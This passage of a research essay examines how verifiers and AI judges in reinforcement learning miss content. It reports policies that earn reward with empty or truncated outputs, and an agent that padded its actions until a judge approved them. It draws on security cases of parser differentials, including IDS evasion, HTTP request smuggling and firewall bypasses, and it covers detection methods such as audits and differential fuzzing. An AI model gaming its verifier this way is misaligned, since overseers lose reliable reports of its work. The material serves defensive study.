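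The same judge caused no such trouble before fine-tuning. It produced the best average score on the mathematics benchmarks, 57.3, compared with 55.0 for rules alone and 55.6 for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. This isn't fully convincing, because the same policy exploited the fine-tuned version, which accepted symbolic answers only somewhat more often in their tests (29.5% against 23.6%). Only the fine-tuned version's prompt included the question, so either the fine-tuning or the prompt could explain why the policy exploited one version and not the other.

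Li and colleagues repeated their runs, which shows how much chance is involved. They trained a policy with half a billion parameters on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and Qwen3-30B judged its answers. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of its 8,000 outputs. Five of ten runs collapsed on MATH, and three of ten on easier school problems. Across all 20 runs, 88% of the false accepts were empty outputs.

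The judge had to find a match with the reference, but it approved empty outputs. These were not cases of missed content, because an empty output has nothing for a parser to miss. An ordinary answer matcher would have rejected them. A simple program could also have rejected them before they reached the judge, although the policy might then have found another way to get approval.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a strict extraction failure. When General-Verifier supplied the reward, all five runs collapsed. The policy wrote solutions that stopped before giving an answer, and the judge generated one itself and marked it correct. Huang and colleagues had trained with General-Verifier and found no sign of exploitation. In their runs, the verifier received an extracted answer instead of a whole solution, but it also worked alongside fixed rules and judged a larger policy, so the cause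 of the difference is uncertain.

These runs also show that a fixed set of test responses can be a poor predictor of what happens in training. In Li and colleagues' tests, General-Verifier wrongly accepted contentless responses on fewer than 4% of questions, yet every run that used it collapsed. Omni-Judge wrongly accepted them on more than 96% of questions in each of three mathematics sets, but training against it did not cause a collapse, because the small policy never discovered the contentless responses that Omni-Judge accepted.

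A stronger policy may benefit less from such responses. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and Qwen3-30B as the judge, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false accepts, all below the threshold for collapse. This fits group-relative training, where a false accept counts most when the rest of the group fails.

In training runs for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex text until the AI judge approved work that should have failed. Adding a check on the style of the actions stopped this in later runs.

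### Judges that resist

A judge can be trained to reject contentless answers. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge wrongly accepted the ten responses 0.1% of the time on average, though none of them were in its training data. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's. Zhao and colleagues did not test the judge as a source of reward in training.

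Li and colleagues ran that test by fine-tuning Qwen3-30B on a mixture of correct answers, ordinary wrong answers and contentless responses, then repeating the ten runs on each set of problems. No run collapsed. On MATH, the average number of false accepts per run fell from 655 to 42. Across both sets, the number of empty outputs among the false accepts fell from 11,594 to 74. However, the outputs in two of the ten MATH runs still became very short.

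Fine-tuning did not protect every judge equally well. For Omni-Judge, the simplest version left the false-accept rate on unfamiliar responses at about 32%. Balancing the training examples across nine types of response reduced it to 10%, but the judge still wrongly accepted a further set of newly discovered responses 12% of the time.

In tests by Huang and colleagues, discriminative verifiers, which return a verdict without first writing out reasoning, resisted the same patterns. The larger of the two, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of each of the six main types of contentless or misleading answer. When it served as the judge in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score, and accuracy kept rising.

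Huang and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reasoning text offers more opportunities for an answer to mislead the judge, and training on a simple choice between right and wrong may teach a model to ignore irrelevant wording. The second seems more important, because skipping the reasoning was not enough in Zhao and colleagues' main test. The general-purpose judges there also had to reply with only yes or no, and some of them accepted most of the contentless responses.

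A stronger general-purpose judge can also help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies to satisfy lists of criteria in medicine and science, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of ordinary verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. Under GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off, whereas under GPT-OSS-120B the two rose together. Of the criteria that GPT-OSS-120B newly marked as met, the panel considered 15% to 28% unmet, with no upward trend.

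### Judges that reject too much

Some judges make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a model used to score mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Recent judges err toward approval on some tasks and toward rejection on others. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether an agent had completed a task on a computer. Wrongful approvals outnumbered wrongful rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Two-thirds of all errors were approvals of incomplete tasks. GPT-5.2 and a Claude Haiku model were among the stricter judges, catching more failures but also rejecting more successes.

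In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Claude and Gemini judges made more than three wrongful rejections for every wrongful approval when grading legal research against a list of criteria. GPT-5.4 made about 1.3. An answer had to meet every criterion to pass, so one wrongful rejection could fail a correct answer. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all 20 of its criteria passes only 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of the time.

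Changing the model behind a judge can reduce one kind of error but increase the other. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) found that running the verifier Archipelago on GPT-5.4 removed about 27 wrongful approvals per pass through the test set but added about 238 wrongful rejections. For another verifier, Gandalf, the same model removed about 78 wrongful approvals and added 44 wrongful rejections. Even Archipelago's trade-off might be worthwhile in training if a policy could learn to trigger the wrongful approvals. In a benchmark, the added rejections would make good systems look much worse than they are.

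## What has computer security learned from programs that read one input differently?

Security engineers have learned that a guard protects a system only if it reads each input the way the program behind it will, or refuses inputs that the two might read differently. This has been hard to do. Researchers described such mismatches involving network monitors in 1998 and web servers in 2005, and were still finding new ones in 2025.

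In each case, a guard receives an input, such as a web request, extracts the parts that matter and checks them. If the check passes, a second program, the target, reads the same bytes and acts on them. Let G(x) be what the guard extracts from an input x, T(x) what the target extracts, and C the check. The guard computes C(G(x)), but the system is safe only if C(T(x)) holds. When G(x) and T(x) differ, C(G(x)) can hold even though C(T(x)) does not, no matter how good C is.

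A parser differential, in which two programs read the same input differently, can arise without a mistake in either program. If a standard allows two readings of the same bytes, both programs can follow it and still disagree. Someone who tested each program separately would find nothing wrong.

### Network monitors that reassembled the wrong message

In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), Ptacek and Newsham studied intrusion detection systems, which watch copies of a network's traffic for signs of attack. At the time, most of these systems searched the traffic for strings of text that appear in known attacks. But computers send data in packets, which can arrive out of order or in fragments, so the system had to reassemble the data before searching it. The receiving computer reassembled the same data separately.

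An attacker could make the two results differ in two ways. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver discards, and the extra characters break up the string the monitor is looking for. In an evasion attack, the receiver accepts a packet that the monitor discards, so part of the attack is missing from the monitor's copy. In both cases, the monitor's search works correctly, but on text that differs from what the receiver reads.

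Some of these differences came from the operating systems. When two fragments overlapped with different contents, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that arrived first. Linux and 4.4BSD let the newer data overwrite the older in some positions, as the internet standard suggested. A monitor watching both kinds of computer needed to read the same fragments in two ways, and it could not determine from the packets alone which was right. It also could not determine whether a packet would expire before reaching the receiver, or whether the receiver had run out of memory and dropped it.

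Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products with an attack that all four recognised in its ordinary form. None recognised it once the data was split into fragments. One product, Network Flight Recorder, could reassemble a fragmented packet in a separate test but still missed the attack in a fragmented connection. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that a skilled attacker could completely elude every system they examined.

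Some repairs were easy, such as checking each packet's checksum, a number that reveals damaged data. The ambiguous cases were harder because the monitor needed a second source of information, such as a list of the operating systems on the network. Ptacek and Newsham also suggested raising an alarm at very abnormal traffic, such as a connection made up entirely of overlapping pieces, which is almost certainly an attack. Such an alarm could not identify the attack, but it was better than no alarm.

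They also found that making the monitor stricter did not solve the problem. A monitor that rejects more packets is harder to fool by insertion but easier to evade, because it only watches the network and the packets it rejects still reach the receiver. Strict parsing protects a system only when the checker can also block the input it rejects.

### Web servers that disagreed about where a request ends

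Browsers and web servers communicate using a protocol called HTTP. Many sites put a proxy in front of the server to pass requests on, and the proxy may also store copies of popular pages. A browser can send several requests over one connection, so every program on the route must work out where one request ends and the next begins. In *HTTP Request Smuggling*, Linhart, Klein and colleagues (2005) showed what happens when two programs disagree about where a request ends.

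In their simplest example, a request contained two different values for its length. Some servers refused it, and others used one value and ignored the other. Sun's web server used the first value, while Sun's proxy used the second. The proxy therefore treated some of the text as the body of one request, while the server treated it as the start of another, which the proxy had never examined.

An attacker could use this to make a proxy store the wrong page under an address, so that later visitors received that page. Other versions of the attack got a request past a firewall or sent one with another user's credentials. Linhart and colleagues listed about 25 vulnerable pairs of products, involving eight proxies, caches and firewalls. One pair used the same version of the Apache server in both roles, so running the same software at both ends does not guarantee that both will read a request the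 same way.

In some pairs, one program was plainly at fault. Microsoft's IIS 5.0 server, for example, stopped reading certain long requests too early and treated the rest as a new request. In other pairs, the standard was part of the problem. PortSwigger's *HTTP request smuggling* explains that HTTP/1 has two ways to show where a request ends. One header gives the length of the body in bytes, and another marks the body as a series of chunks, each with its own length.

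The specification said that the second header overrides the first and that a message with both "ought to be handled as an error", but it did not require servers to reject such a message. In July, Nottingham (2021) told the HTTP working group that researchers appeared to have found a setup in which smuggling was possible even if the programs followed the specification closely. He asked whether the group should make the "ought" a firmer requirement. His message is the clearest evidence from HTTP that a parser differential can occur without a faulty program.

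Two weeks earlier, the developers of the web server nginx had decided to refuse these requests. Until then, nginx had followed the rule and ignored the stated length. In the note on the change, *Disabled requests with both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding*, Dounin (2021) acknowledges that the handling was "strictly defined" but calls rejection the most secure approach. The standard forbids clients to send both headers, so the developers expected to see them together only in attacks. Refusing such requests would therefore hardly affect honest users.

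Software makers also issued fixes after the 2005 paper, but Linhart and colleagues had warned that the problem would be fully solved only if every device parsed HTTP in the same strict way, which they thought unlikely to happen soon. Twenty years later, Kettle argued in *HTTP/1.1 must die* that six years of further countermeasures had hidden the problem without fixing it. His examples included flaws at the infrastructure companies Akamai, Cloudflare and Netlify that had exposed tens of millions of websites.

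Jeffries (2025), in *What about http 1 must die?*, a reply on the Squid proxy's mailing list, called Kettle's work a list of theoretical flaws that might occur in a badly designed program. He pointed out that following the standard's security requirements prevents a number of them. That is probably true of the cases he had in mind, but flaws in working systems of that size are hard to call theoretical. Nottingham's message also suggests that following the standard was not always enough.

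### Certificates that named different websites

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to a domain name. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser verifies the signature and compares the name in the certificate with the site it is visiting.

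In *PKI Layer Cake*, Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009) found several ways for a certificate authority and a browser to extract different names from the same certificate. The field that identifies the site could contain more than one name, and programs had no common rule for choosing between them. The widely used software library OpenSSL returned only the first name, Firefox trusted only the last, and Internet Explorer trusted all of them. An authority could therefore check one name and issue a certificate that a browser accepted for another.

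A second mismatch involved the null character, which many programs treat as the end of a piece of text. According to Mozilla (2009), the organisation behind Firefox, most authorities would issue a certificate for a name with a null character in the middle if the applicant owned the domain after it. Most browsers stopped reading at the null and used the part before it, even though nobody had checked that the applicant owned that name.

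An attacker could thus get a working certificate for any site and intercept traffic to it, including bank transactions. Firefox also relied on secure connections for its own updates, so an attacker could have delivered a malicious update. The signature check worked correctly, since the authority had signed the certificate, but the authority had read a different name from the one the browser read.

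Mozilla fixed Firefox and its other affected products, and several companies coordinated their responses. It was not obvious who should make the repairs. Kaminsky and colleagues said the makers of cryptographic libraries had to fix the name mismatches, and possibly browser makers and certificate authorities did too.

### Signatures on a part of the message that nobody used

XML signature wrapping produces the same disagreement inside a single message. XML is a text format that nests labelled elements inside one another. Many organisations use signed XML messages to tell one website that a user has logged in through another. A signature can cover just one element, identified by a label.

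The program that verifies the signature follows this label to the element, but the application that acts on the message may look for the element in its usual position. An attacker can move the signed element elsewhere and put a forged one in its place. The signature is still valid, but it covers data that the application no longer uses. Michael McIntosh and Paula Austel described this attack in 2005. In 2012, Juraj Somorovsky and colleagues found such flaws in 11 of the 14 login frameworks they examined.

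The standard allowed a signature to cover any part of a message and left applications to make sure they used the signed part. One good repair is for the verifier to give the application the exact element it checked, so the application doesn't search for the element again and can't pick a different one.

### Formats simple enough to compare

Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson, who co-wrote the certificate paper, helped turn cases like these into a general theory called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. Patterson and Robert Hansen introduced the approach in 2005, and Sassaman and Patterson developed it further in 2011. It treats the inputs that a program accepts as a language, in the mathematical sense of a set of strings. In this view, every program that takes input contains a parser for some language, even if its programmers never wrote one as a separate component.

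LangSec's central hypothesis is that software becomes more vulnerable as its input language becomes more complex. Designers should therefore choose the simplest format that meets their needs. A program should also check that the whole input fits the format before acting on any of it, and reject input that doesn't. Otherwise it may act on the first half of a message before discovering that the second half is malformed.

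The argument for simple formats rests partly on automata theory, the mathematics of abstract machines that read strings. For the simplest formats, known as regular languages, a program can always determine whether a guard and a target accept exactly the same inputs. Each parser is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states. If one has m states and the other n, the program runs them side by side and examines at most m × n pairs of states. The parsers differ only if some input leads to a pair in which one machine accepts and the other rejects.

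Formats with nested structure usually need a more powerful description, a context-free grammar. No procedure can decide for every pair of such grammars whether they describe the same language. The proof uses Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, which is that no procedure can decide for every program whether it eventually stops.

No procedure can always tell whether two context-free grammars produce the same strings. For any program P, one can write a context-free grammar that produces every string except a complete record of P running until it stops. If P never stops, no such record exists, so the grammar produces every string. Testing whether it matches a trivial grammar that produces every string would therefore reveal whether P stops, and Turing showed that no procedure can determine this for every program.

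This result rules out only a method that works for every pair of grammars. A developer may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree. Such a method does exist for a narrower class of nested formats, which includes the basic grammar of JSON, a common format for web data. Testers can also find differences between parsers of any complexity by trying many inputs.

The comparison is also incomplete because two parsers can accept exactly the same inputs and still extract different contents from them, as Sun's proxy and web server did with the two stated lengths. Similarly, a flaw in Android made public in 2013 involved apps that contained two files with the same name. The program that checked the app's signature used one file, and the program that installed the app used the other. A safe design needs parsers that agree on what an input means as well as on whether it is valid.

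### The tradition of accepting malformed input

LangSec reverses the advice of Jon Postel, an early internet engineer, who told programmers to be strict about what their programs send and tolerant about what they accept. This advice helped the early internet work because different people had written its programs, often with small errors, and tolerant programs could still communicate.

The current HTTP/1.1 standard, RFC Editor's *RFC 9112* from 2022, retains traces of this tradition. Some early servers could not read the body of a message unless a line ending followed it, so some old browsers added one. The standard forbids newer browsers from doing this, but still recommends some tolerance from servers "in the interest of robustness".

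Each such allowance gives programs another way to differ. When a certain control character appears on its own in the wrong place, the same standard lets a program either treat that part of the message as invalid or replace the character with a space. Programs may also accept a non-standard line ending in some parts of a message but not in others. In 2023, someone asked the RFC Editor to extend this tolerance to one more part, arguing that the exception complicated parsers and made smuggling harder to prevent. The reviewer rejected the change, replying that the difference was intentional.

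Tolerating malformed input is much less dangerous when only one program reads it, since no second program can interpret it differently. When a guard checks input before it reaches the target, the guard must interpret every extra form the target accepts in the same way the target does. The case for strictness is therefore strongest in systems with a guard. However, a strict guard will also block honest senders who produce malformed input. The nginx developers could easily refuse an ambiguous request because they did not expect honest senders to produce it.

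### Testing five web firewalls

In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website's own software. They tested firewalls from Cloudflare, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as well as the open-source ModSecurity. They put the firewalls in front of small applications built with seven popular web frameworks, the software that reads requests for a site.

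Akhavani and colleagues took simple attacks that firewalls normally blocked and changed other parts of the request, leaving the attack itself undisguised, though attackers often rely on disguise. A fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of altered inputs, made the changes. They counted a bypass only if the firewall let the request through and the framework then recovered the attack intact.

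The second condition made a large difference. Most firewalls failed open, letting malformed requests through because they could not parse them. If every such request had counted as a bypass, the total could have exceeded half of the altered requests. But much of the time, the framework could not read the request either.

The fuzzer produced 373,670 requests. After removing bypasses that contained unnecessary changes, the researchers had 1,207 left, which they sorted into 24 classes.

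| Format of the request | Unique bypasses | Classes | What the changes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipart form, often used to upload files | 351 | 12 | Separators between parts, and headers |
| XML | 299 | 7 | Document structure, misplaced fields and headers |
| JSON | 557 | 5 | Field names, the characters around them, and headers |

The total of 1,207 counts each combination of firewall and framework separately, so one technique could be counted several times. The 24 classes better indicate how many different weaknesses there were. Every framework was open to at least one bypass. The abstract counts all five firewalls as bypassed, but the detailed results show no bypasses of Amazon's. Akhavani and colleagues cite that result as evidence that proper parsing can prevent the problem.

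In one multipart bypass, the firewall and the framework divided the same request differently. A marker separates the parts of a multipart request, and an old standard allows the sender to write the marker in several pieces. The framework joined the pieces, following the standard. The firewall ignored the pieces and used a different marker that also appeared in the request, so it divided the body in the wrong places and missed the attack.

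The JSON results suggest that LangSec's advice about simple formats helps only if programs enforce the format's grammar. JSON's grammar is short and strict, yet it had the most bypasses. This doesn't mean JSON is the least safe format, because the counts also depend on which changes the fuzzer tried. In three of the five JSON classes, the request contained characters that the grammar forbids in that position, and at least one framework read it anyway.

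To find out how many real sites might be affected, the researchers looked at the password-reset pages of 100 fairly popular websites. Most sites used a simpler format for form data than the three tested. More than 90% accepted requests that the researchers had converted into multipart form, so an attacker could often choose the format with the most useful weaknesses. But the researchers had excluded about half of the 100 sites, so the percentage comes from roughly 50 at most. They also sent no attacks to these sites, so the result does not show how many could be breached.

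All the affected vendors acknowledged the findings. Google paid a reward, Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rule set with a newer one that dealt with the bypasses. Akhavani and colleagues did not blame the vendors, who have to keep their customers' existing software working. The researchers also built HTTP-Normalizer, a filter that rewrites or refuses irregular requests before a firewall reads them.

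### How far the comparison with AI verifiers holds

An AI verifier that misses content has the same basic weakness as these guards. A firewall that lets through a request it cannot parse gives, in effect, a vacuous pass.

The comparison works best when a second program determines what an output means. In SWE-bench, that program was the testing tool. For a command written by an AI agent, it is the program that runs the command. In such cases T(x) exists, and a developer can compare the verifier's reading with it. The lesson from XML signatures also applies, and the safest verifier forwards exactly what it checked.

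A fact-checker has no such second program. Its extractor has to match a human reader, and two careful readers can disagree about which claims a paragraph makes. A developer can still run two claim extractors on the same text and compare the results, but a difference does not show which extractor is right, and the comparison won't reveal a claim that both miss. LangSec's main remedy is also hard to apply here. A grader can require a mathematical answer in a format simple enough to recognise in full, but no simple grammar covers everything an essay might assert.

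The adversary is different too. Ptacek and Newsham read an operating system's source code to find where it discards packets, then designed attacks from what they learned. A model in training doesn't need such information, because it can find gaps by chance and reward then reinforces exploiting them. The fuzzer in *WAFFLED* also found gaps without information about how the firewalls worked.

But the fuzzer was designed to produce strange inputs, while a language model mostly produces ordinary text. Many of the web bypasses depended on characters that no legitimate client would send, so a test built on such inputs could miss the gaps that a model's ordinary text exposes. This difference would shrink if a model could read its verifier's code or tended to look for flaws.

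The finding about strict network monitors applies almost unchanged to verifiers that extract claims from text. Claimify, for example, drops ambiguous sentences. If a verifier uses it and approves the whole text based on the remaining claims, the dropped sentences reach the reader unchecked, just as the rejected packets reached the receiving computer. Strict extraction is safe only if the verifier also withholds approval from the text it doesn't extract.

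Strict parsing should cause fewer problems in training than on the web. A firewall has to handle old software that nobody will update, whereas a model in training can learn to write what the parser accepts, provided that it produces the required format often enough at the start to earn some reward. Benchmarks are more like the web, because they test finished models that cannot adapt.

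## How can a developer tell that content is being missed?

A developer needs information from outside the verifier to tell that content is being missed. The verifier's log typically lists the items that the parser extracted and the result of each check, so a violation that the parser missed does not appear in the log, and the approval looks like any other.

### What the training record cannot reveal

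Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that even a complete record of training has this limit. They considered a verifier that stays the same throughout training and accepts every correct output, so its only mistakes are false accepts. Let p be the share of outputs it accepts, which is also the average reward, and let q be the share of those accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of all outputs that are correct is then

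c = p(1 − q).

Suppose training raises p from 60% to 70% while q rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has gone up, but c has fallen from 48% to 42%. In general, if p′ and q′ are the rates at which p and q change, correctness falls whenever

pq′ > (1 − q)p′.

The left side is the correctness lost as false accepts make up a larger share of the accepted outputs, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more outputs overall.

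Moya and colleagues modelled training as a continuous series of tiny adjustments, each in the direction that raises the reward fastest. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct outputs, false accepts and rejected outputs. Each gradient points in the direction of adjustment that makes its kind of output more likely most quickly. Then q grows exactly when

(s₂ − s₁)·(s₁ − s₃) + q‖s₂ − s₁‖² > 0.

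The first term is positive if adjustments that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also tend to favour false accepts over correct outputs. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q if the gradients stay the same. False accepts can therefore reinforce themselves, but the growth may stop because the gradients change during training. In simulations with small models that chose among fixed responses, correctness kept rising when false accepts initially made up 10% of accepted outputs. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

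The training record cannot show whether the verifier accepts wrong outputs. Suppose two training runs have the same model, verifier and random choices but different true standards for the task, so that every accepted output is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second. The verifier gives the same rewards in both runs, so the model changes in the same way and the records are identical. A monitor that uses only the record must therefore raise an alarm in both runs or in neither.

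The same argument shows that a monitor cannot be guaranteed to identify the false accepts, even when some are known to exist. No correction based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce false accepts without also reducing correct outputs. More detailed logging does not help, and neither does the common practice of penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point.

The proof shows that no guarantee can cover every possible standard of correctness, but a monitor may still succeed on a particular task. The record includes the outputs, so someone who knows the task may recognise a bad one, but they would be using knowledge that the reward does not contain. A forum member questioned two of DeepSeek's proofs in this way.

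### What audits add

Moya and colleagues then added audits, each of which shows whether one accepted output is correct. They tested the idea on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, giving a twelve-digit answer. The verifier compared only the last two digits with the right answer, so it in effect missed the other ten. Each prompt also included a hint that was right in the last two digits and wrong elsewhere, so a model could pass by copying it.

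The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints, and answers that the verifier would reject, then ran 20 rounds of group-relative training with 16 outputs per round. In some runs, a program audited a random sample of accepted outputs. It used the false accepts it found to estimate which adjustment would make such outputs more likely, then subtracted that adjustment from the normal training step. A "projected" version first removed the part of the adjustment that would have changed the overall acceptance rate.

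The table gives averages over five runs, measured on new problems.

| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Accepted by the verifier | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| No correction | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Simple correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Simple correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| Projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
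| Projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

After training, the reward was about 99% in every case, but true correctness ranged from 2.2% to 98.4%, so a developer watching only the reward could not have told the worst run from the best.

Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs worked almost as well as auditing all of them. In the projected version, it reduced the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72. The projection sped up learning but did not improve the final result. After five rounds, correctness was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

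The experiment favoured audits because every audit gave the right answer and false accepts were common, making up 39% of all outputs at the start. If only one accepted output in 1,000 had been wrong, 72 random audits would have had about a 7% chance of finding an error. The model had also learned to copy hints before the reinforcement learning began, so the results show how quickly reward can spread an existing habit, but not how soon a model would discover one.

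### Planting known violations

A developer can measure a parser's extraction recall on known violations by adding them to outputs and counting how many the parser extracts. The final verdicts alone do not give this figure, because they also reflect mistakes by the check.

*FactReview* (2026), which checks claims in scientific papers, similarly measures extraction separately. It divides the number of extracted claims that match a reference list by the length of the list. This requires compiling a complete list of the claims in each paper first, whereas a tester who plants violations only needs to know what they added.

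Planted sentences should resemble the errors that models make. If the tester writes only short, plain falsehoods, the parser may find them all and still miss false claims inside conditions or advice.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) used a fuzzer to test verifiers before any training. Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic answers, software commands and short programs, along with a stricter version of each. The faulty verifiers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong outputs respectively, and the strict ones accepted none. This is weak evidence that the strict verifiers are good, because Ray designed them to catch the same kinds of mistake that the fuzzer produced.

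The effects of individual repairs are more useful for detecting missed content. The faulty arithmetic verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong outputs because it took the first number it found as the answer. Improving extraction by requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the false accepts to 28, and a stricter comparison of numbers removed the rest.

Ray also tested existing tools. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 outputs that Ray had classed as wrong. All ten contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether they were wrong depends on what the task required. A structured-data validator accepted none of 80 bad commands, but it had failed to parse any of them. As in Xin's audit, the false-accept rate means little without the verdict coverage.

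Planted violations can also make a verifier look better than it is on real outputs. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that its verifier accepted 3 of 800 cases built to be invalid (0.38%), but 2 of 100 outputs that human annotators had judged invalid (2%). Two cases are too few to establish that the rates differ, but a planted test covers only the kinds of violation that the tester thought of. Similarly, the audit that Arunkumar and colleagues ran before training predicted the kind of damage better than its size.

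### Measuring the unread text

A developer can also look for parts of an output that don't affect what the parser extracts. *Blind Spots* (Brodin, Sultanik and Surovič, 2023) defines a blind spot as any input that can be changed arbitrarily without affecting a program's output. To test a claim extractor this way, a developer could change the facts in one sentence, rerun the extractor and compare the two lists of claims. If the lists are the same, the extractor probably ignored that sentence.

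This works on a model's real outputs, and nobody has to decide which statements are true. But it requires at least one extra run per sentence. An extractor based on a language model may also give slightly different lists for the same text, so the developer must measure how much they vary.

A version that takes less work links each claim to its source sentence and lists the sentences with no claims. This can miss a lot, because an extractor may take one fact from a sentence and leave out another, as DnD sometimes did in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. The list will also contain false alarms, since many sentences have no factual claim to extract.

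Neither version detects text that the parser reads but distorts. If an extractor drops the "if" from a conditional statement, changing the rest of the sentence still changes the extracted claim.

### Comparing two parsers

Differential testing gives the same input to two or more programs and looks for differences in how they handle it. The tester doesn't need to know the right result in advance, because any disagreement is something to investigate. When a fuzzer generates the inputs, the method is called differential fuzzing.

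*The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare 32 web servers, 12 proxies and seven cloud services. Each server returned what it had parsed from a request, including the address, headers and body. Each proxy forwarded requests to a program that sent back exactly what it received, which showed what the proxy had done to the requests. Some earlier tools examined only what proxies forwarded, so they could not detect mistakes in the servers behind the proxies.

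The fuzzer also tracked which parts of some servers' code each request ran. It further changed requests that produced new patterns of behaviour, unless they had already caused a disagreement, because changing those would mostly have revealed the same flaw again.

Most differences in how web servers interpret requests are harmless, so Kallus and colleagues added two filters. The first removed differences that the HTTP standard permits. The second kept a request only if servers still interpreted it differently after it had passed through at least one proxy, because many proxies correct irregular requests. The researchers found 122 distinct discrepancies and judged 39 of them exploitable. Developers had fixed 68 of the 122 by the time of the paper.

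Several discrepancies came from number parsers in programming languages' standard libraries. These parsers accept number formats that HTTP does not allow, so a server and its proxy could read different lengths. Google and Akamai each tried to fix another flaw, but when the researchers tested again, they found that neither fix fully prevented the attack. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison after repairing a parser.

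### Three readers of one model file

*PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) applied differential fuzzing to pickle, a Python file format often used to share AI models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and a malicious one can run harmful code when a user loads it. Python's standard distribution includes three programs that read these files. Two load them, one written in Python and the other in C. The third, pickletools, lists the instructions without running them, and security scanners use it to look for dangerous instructions.

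Pickle has no official specification, so Applegate and Kellas studied the three readers to work out which instructions were valid. Their fuzzer generated files of up to 20 random instructions and gave each file to all three readers under the same conditions. It recorded a discrepancy if only some readers reported an error, or if the two loaders ended with different contents in memory.

A one-week run produced more than 42 million files that caused disagreements about errors and roughly 1,500 that caused differences in memory. These came from only 13 distinct discrepancies, and the fuzzer found all of them within six minutes. A shorter run with larger inputs added one more. The C loader differed from the other two parsers in nine of the 14, pickletools in four and the Python loader in one.

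Four of the discrepancies could let a malicious file get past a scanner. In a demonstration of one of these, pickletools stopped with an error on a file that both loaders could read. The scanner printed the error, but its summary listed zero infected files. It also listed zero scanned files, which a user could easily overlook.

A researcher who had not seen the fuzzer's results spent about 60 hours examining the three readers by hand and also found 14 discrepancies. Ten were the same, and each method missed four that the other found. Of the four the fuzzer missed, two required very large numbers and two depended on a precise relation between one value and the size of the file.

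### When both parsers miss the same thing

Two searches can provide an estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one search finds a items, the other finds b, and m items appear in both lists. If the searches are independent, the second should find the same share of the first search's items as it finds of all items, so the estimated total is

N = ab / m.

For the pickle readers, this gives 14 × 14 / 10, or 19.6. Together, the two searches found 18 different discrepancies, so by this estimate one or two remained. The true number is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one search to find is often hard for the other.

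The same problem can make a comparison of claim extractors useless. Suppose a text contains 100 claims and two extractors miss the same 20. Their lists agree completely, and the formula gives 80 × 80 / 80 = 80, which suggests that they missed nothing. If each had missed a random 20 instead, they would have shared about 64 claims, and the formula would have given about 100, the correct total.

Using different programmers does not ensure independence. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 independently written versions of a program. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Probably not*, summarises the result: independent versions of the same specification often contain similar errors.

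Sometimes checks miss the same content because they share a parser. All the public pickle scanners that Applegate and Kellas knew of relied on pickletools, so running several of them would give a website little protection against a file that pickletools could not read. AI judges can also make the same mistakes as one another. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading judge models provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

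Disagreement is more informative than agreement, but it does not show which parser or judge is right. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a GPT-family model re-examined 105 chains of reasoning that a verifier had approved, and it rejected 34 of them. Of those 34, 25 had reached the correct final answer, so the model may have found bad reasoning behind a correct answer or may have been wrong. The text it received also left out some intermediate details, so missing content could have affected its judgments too. Without a human or formal check of the same chains, nobody can tell how many of the rejections were right.

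### Reading a sample of approved outputs

People reviewing approved outputs can find violations that no tester anticipated and every parser missed. They should review a random sample, because choosing only suspicious outputs leaves out those in which the verifier detected nothing unusual. They must also read each output in full, because the extracted claims omit whatever the parser missed.

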